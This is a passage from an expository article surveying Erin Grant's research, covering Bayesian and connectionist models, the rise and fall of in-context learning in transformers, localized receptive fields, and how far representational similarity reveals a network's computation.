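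The more specific answer in the 2024 argument is that neural networks can supply the missing mechanism. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) develops a similar position. It accepts that networks weaken the case for symbols as the mind's actual mechanism, but holds that knowing which symbolic system a network approximates still helps explain what the network does.

This position is hard to prove wrong, because when behavior departs from the Bayesian ideal, Griffiths, Grant and their co-authors suggest that the system may be approximating that ideal with limited resources. Predicting human behavior is a stricter test. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) reports that models combining Bayesian and connectionist approaches predicted people's choices better than traditional models in four case studies of concept learning.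 The hybrids could mimic Bayesian priors, but they also captured heuristics and biases that violate the simple assumptions of Bayesian models. These results support combining the two approaches and suggest that a purely Bayesian account misses some of what people do.

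## Work at UCL on in-context learning and internal representations

Most of the behavioral tests in Grant's dissertation were on networks that had finished training. At UCL, she and Andrew Saxe studied how networks change during training and whether two networks that behave alike must also have similar representations.

### In-context learning can disappear

If a prompt defines a made-up word, a language model can often use it correctly. This is an example of in-context learning (ICL), which, unlike MAML, leaves the network's weights unchanged. In-weights learning (IWL) means answering from associations stored in the weights during training, as when a model names the capital of France.

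In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that a network can develop ICL and then lose it while its training loss, the error on its training examples, continues to fall. Researchers had mostly assumed that ICL would persist in this case. Developers rely on that assumption when they train small models for unusually long periods to get good performance at a low running cost. Aaditya Singh and Stephanie Chan were co-first authors, and Saxe and Felix Hill were co-senior authors. Grant was fourth of six, which suggests a supporting role.

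The team trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on images of handwritten characters. Each input contained eight labeled images, followed by a query image for the network to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the query, so the network could find a match and copy its label, which is in-context learning (ICL). Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorize the labels instead, which is in-weights learning (IWL).

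Because both strategies give the right answer on the training data, the team needed a separate test for each. The ICL test used two characters per input and randomly relabelled them 0 and 1 each time, which made memorized labels useless. Guessing would score 50%. In the IWL test, the labels were the same as in training but none of the eight images matched the query, so the model had no matching label to copy.

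The standard network had 12 layers and learned 1,600 characters from 20 images of each. The team ran each experiment from two random starting points, usually for 50 million training steps. An earlier study led by Chan had used the same settings but stopped after 500,000 steps, before ICL reached its peak. In the longer runs, accuracy on the ICL test rose and then fell, while accuracy on the IWL test slowly increased. The training loss kept falling, so a developer watching only the loss would not have noticed the drop in ICL accuracy.

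The loss can fall even when every training answer is already correct, because it also depends on the network's confidence. If the network gives the right label a probability of 0.99, the loss is about 0.01; at 0.999, it is about 0.001. The team suspected that IWL has an advantage in lowering the loss further. To find a match, a transformer spreads its attention over several items in the input, so the match is never perfect, but a memorized label doesn't depend on finding a match. They did not test this idea in the 2023 paper.

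### What slows the decline

The team varied the network and the data to see what would make ICL last.

| Change | Effect on ICL |
|---|---|
| More layers | No consistent effect |
| Wider layers | Higher peak, slower decline |
| More images per character (10 to 20) | Higher peak, faster decline |
| More characters | Higher peak, slower decline |
| Some characters moderately more common than others | Much later peak, slow decline |
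| A few characters extremely common | ICL never appeared |
| Moderate L2 regularization | No decline in the time tested |

L2 regularization penalizes large weights, and its success suggests that ICL needs smaller weights than IWL does. However, it left the network with little or no IWL, and ICL faded again when the penalty was too strong. Stopping training at the right moment was the only effective way the team found to keep both abilities.

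They also found some evidence that the two strategies compete for space in the network. When they trained networks on data that only one strategy could solve, extra width consistently helped IWL but not ICL. Wider networks therefore probably keep ICL longer because IWL interferes with it less, rather than because they are better at ICL. Regularizing only the parts of the network thought to store memorized information also preserved ICL, while regularizing only the attention layers did not. This evidence is indirect because the team had not identified the circuits that carry out either strategy.

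The main limitation is that the team did not train a large language model. Their closest experiment replaced the images with word vectors from Meta's LLaMA models, and ICL faded there too whenever it appeared. Ordinary text has many different words, some much more common than others, and both properties delayed the decline in the experiments. The team suggested this as one reason nobody had documented the effect in language models.

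### A hybrid strategy with shared circuits

Grant's five co-authors returned to the problem with Sara Dragutinović, but without Grant. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), they used a two-layer transformer, small enough for them to trace its circuits, and inputs with only two labelled images before the query.

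They found that the strategy that replaced ICL was a hybrid, in which the network used memorized associations to choose among the labels in its input. They called this context-constrained in-weights learning. In a new test, the correct label appeared in the input but next to the wrong image. The fully trained network chose it 98.7% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between the two labels. When the correct label was missing from the input, the network did barely better than chance.

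ICL and the hybrid also share a circuit, in which the second layer finds a label in the input and copies it to the output. During the ICL phase, the first layer attaches information about each image to the label that follows it, so the second layer can find the label whose image resembles the query. The first layer later stops doing this, and the second layer finds the label through memorized associations instead. To check that the second layer had barely changed, the researchers put its final weights into earlier versions of the network. These versions behaved almost the same as before the swap, and ICL still rose and fell across them.

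This sharing helps explain why ICL appears at all if the hybrid will later replace it. On data that only ICL could solve, the network was stuck for a long time, but it learned ICL quickly when the team gave it the trained second layer of a network that had ended up with the hybrid. The hybrid therefore helps ICL emerge as it slowly develops, even though the two later compete for the first layer. The 2023 account of competition was correct but incomplete, and the team calls this mix of cooperation and competition "coopetition".

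The follow-up also supports the earlier suspicion about imperfect matches. When one of the labelled images was identical to the query, ICL persisted in the small network and showed no sign of declining in the 12-layer setup from 2023.

### Explanations for the switch

Two other groups have tried to explain the switch without tracing circuits. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* compares two ideal Bayesian learners. One has a prior limited to the training tasks, so it memorizes them. The other has a prior over the whole range those tasks came from, so it generalizes to new ones. Memorizing eventually gives a lower training loss but is more complex, especially when there are many tasks. A learner that weighs fit against complexity will therefore generalize at first and switch to memorizing once there is enough data to justify the added complexity.

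This account has three adjustable parameters and predicted transformers' outputs almost perfectly in three kinds of task. It also correctly predicted that the time before the switch grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks, which agrees with the slower decline that Singh, Chan and colleagues saw with more characters. It is a computational-level explanation in Marr's terms, so it is compatible with the shared circuits, which belong to the algorithmic level.

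*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) offers a simpler account, in which the network moves toward the memorizing solution throughout training. Its early, rough approximation of that solution happens to resemble the generalizing one, so ICL fades as the approximation improves. The mathematical theory describes models whose internal features stay fixed, but the paper reports that transformers pass through the same kind of approximation. If this also holds for the handwritten characters, the early phase may need less special explanation than the work on competing strategies implies.

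The effect also depends on how a network gets its depth. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reproduced the rise and decline with handwritten characters. It compared a standard 12-layer network with networks that gain layers during training and networks that run the same layers repeatedly. Both alternatives kept more ICL over the same training period but had less IWL.

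Larger models show a similar balance between ICL and IWL. *Toward understanding in-context vs in-weight learning* reports that further training on different collections of prompts can bring out either one in a full language model. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) reports that informative context during training makes language models rely more on the input and store less in their weights. These results make the trade-off more plausible at scale, but they are weaker evidence than observing a large model gain ICL and then lose it over a long training run.

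### Why neurons respond to small regions

A second UCL project was about how training shapes individual neurons. Many neurons in the early sensory areas of the brain respond only to a small part of the input, such as a patch of the visual field or an area of skin. Scientists call this localization, and it is puzzling because many standard learning algorithms instead produce units that respond to the whole input.

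The older explanation for localized units is efficiency. Algorithms that look for a sparse code, in which only a few units are active at a time, learn localized units from natural images. But networks trained to classify images also develop them, even when nothing requires their activity to be sparse. In 2022 Alessandro Ingrosso and Sebastian Goldt reproduced this with a single artificial neuron and linked it to non-Gaussian inputs.

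Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2024), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, worked out which departure from a Gaussian matters. Leon Lufkin was first author and Grant was last. Their neuron receives a row of numbers, like a one-dimensional image, and learns to tell whether the numbers are correlated over short or long distances. Early in training its weights w approximately follow this equation:

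(2/τ) dw/dt = φ(Σ₁w / √(wᵀΣ₁w)) − (Σ₀ + Σ₁)w

Here Σ₀ and Σ₁ describe the short-range and long-range correlations, and τ sets the speed of learning. The last term mainly limits the size of the weights, while φ, which acts on each position separately, determines their shape. If φ grows faster than linearly, large weights outgrow the others and form a local bump. Otherwise the weights settle into a wave or a flat line across the whole input.

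The shape of φ depends on the values that a single position can take, and the team summarized these with excess kurtosis. For values with mean 0 and variance 1, excess kurtosis is the average fourth power minus 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian. For values that are always +1 or −1, it is 1 − 3 = −2, the lowest possible, and for values that are usually near zero but occasionally extreme, it is above 0. The analysis predicts localization when the excess kurtosis is clearly negative and no localization when it is clearly positive.

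Simulations from 30 starting points agreed for two families of data. With inputs of +1 and −1, the equation also predicted the exact position of the bump in 26 of 28 runs. Networks with ten neurons mostly followed the same rule, although some of their neurons failed to localize when the output weights could also change. The team also proved that, under mild conditions, the single neuron never localizes on data from a broad class of "elliptical" distributions, even ones far from Gaussian.

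Independent component analysis, a method closely related to sparse coding, learned localized units from data with an excess kurtosis of 7.66. The new theory predicts that a neuron trained on such data would not localize, so the two explanations make different predictions that researchers could test on natural images. Lufkin and his co-authors used only artificial data, and their neurons did not develop the preference for edges at particular angles that is typical of visual cortex. They showed that localization can arise without a drive for efficiency, but they did not show that it arises this way in the brain.

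### The same function with different representations

Neuroscientists often use representational similarity analysis to compare a brain with a neural network. They measure how similar each system's activity patterns are for every pair of pictures, then check whether the two sets of similarities agree. They often take a close match as a sign that the systems compute in similar ways. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) showed that a close match does not guarantee similar computation and a poor match does not rule it out.

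They studied networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity. The first layer turns an input x into a hidden representation W₁x, and the second turns that into the output W₂W₁x. Multiplying the first layer by any invertible matrix Q, and the second by its inverse, leaves the output unchanged:

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x

Suppose a network has two inputs, (1, 1) and (1, −1), and both layers pass on what they receive unchanged. The two hidden patterns are then the same as the inputs. They are at right angles to each other, so their cosine similarity is 0. It would be 1 if they pointed the same way.

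A second network could multiply the first hidden unit by 10 and the second by 0.1, then undo the change in the next layer by multiplying them by 0.1 and 10. The outputs are still (1, 1) and (1, −1), but the hidden patterns are now (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1), which have a cosine similarity of 99.99 / 100.01, or about 0.9998. A researcher comparing the hidden layers would conclude that the first network treats the inputs as unrelated and the second treats them as nearly identical, although the networks give the same output for every possible input.

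Changing only the second layer does the reverse, giving a new function with the same hidden representation. To show how much freedom there is, the team chose weights that arranged a network's hidden patterns in the shape of an elephant without affecting its performance. They then trained a nonlinear network to recognize handwritten digits and rearranged its hidden patterns for 1,024 images into two elephants without changing its answers on the training images.

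### Noise and meaningful comparisons

Comparisons between networks are more meaningful when the task determines the representation each network uses. Braun and his co-authors identified two groups of solutions for which this is true. Solutions in the first group minimize the combined size of the hidden activity and the output weights, and those in the second minimize the combined size of all the weights. Within either group, every network trained on the same data has the same pattern of similarities between inputs. This pattern can differ between the groups, so comparing networks across them can still understate how alike the networks are.

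Random noise in the weights favors the first group. With suitably scaled noise, the added error grows with this quantity:

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

The first term is the sum of the squared hidden activities over all the inputs X, and the second is the sum of the squared output weights. In the example, the two terms add up to 4 + 2 = 6 before the rescaling and about 200 + 100 = 300 after it, so the rescaled network is roughly 50 times more sensitive. The lowest possible total is about 5.7, and every network that reaches it gives the two inputs a similarity of 0.

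Input noise does not have this effect, because the error it adds depends only on the overall function, which is the same in both networks. Good performance on new data does not determine the representation either. In nonlinear networks, most of the team's changes that preserved the function also made performance deteriorate faster under weight noise, though duplicating neurons did less harm because the noise partly averaged out.

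Connections between neurons in the brain are noisy, which could be one reason brains and artificial networks sometimes develop similar representations. L2 regularization, which preserved ICL in the transformer experiments, also pushes networks toward small weights. But the researchers treat such pressures as an inductive bias that some systems have, so anyone comparing two systems needs a reason to think it applies to both. The same freedom could explain why a brain's activity patterns can drift over time while behavior stays stable.

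Grant also contributed to a broader survey of these comparisons, *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines representational alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree. It gives cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning a common vocabulary for measuring alignment, translating representations into a shared space, and making systems more aligned. Most of its 33 authors are listed alphabetically, so Grant's position in the list doesn't indicate how much she contributed.

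The survey warns that incidental factors, such as the brain's energy limits or which features a network learns most easily, can make two systems look more or less alike than their computations are. Braun, Grant and Saxe give exact conditions for part of this problem, at least in linear networks. The 2023 preprint of *Getting aligned on representational alignment* also describes a study in which models that were very similar or very dissimilar to humans learned new tasks from less data than models in between, so more alignment is not always better.

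ML Anthology's list of Grant's machine learning publications, *Grant, Erin*, has no papers from 2026, but that August she gave a combined keynote and tutorial on internal representations at the Conference on Cognitive Computational Neuroscience. She presented *Adaptive, degenerate, and yet comparable* with Braun, Eleanor Holton of Princeton and Marvin Theiss of the University of Tübingen. They argued that researchers should study why different representations can support the same behavior, and what else each one makes possible, such as learning a related task.

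The tutorial used three networks that solve the same task with different representations. Participants learned to tell them apart by withholding some of the training data and examining how the networks then behaved. This brings behavioral testing back into the study of representations, though it cannot detect every difference. The rescaling in the example above leaves every output unchanged, so a researcher could detect it only by looking inside the network, disturbing its weights or training it further.
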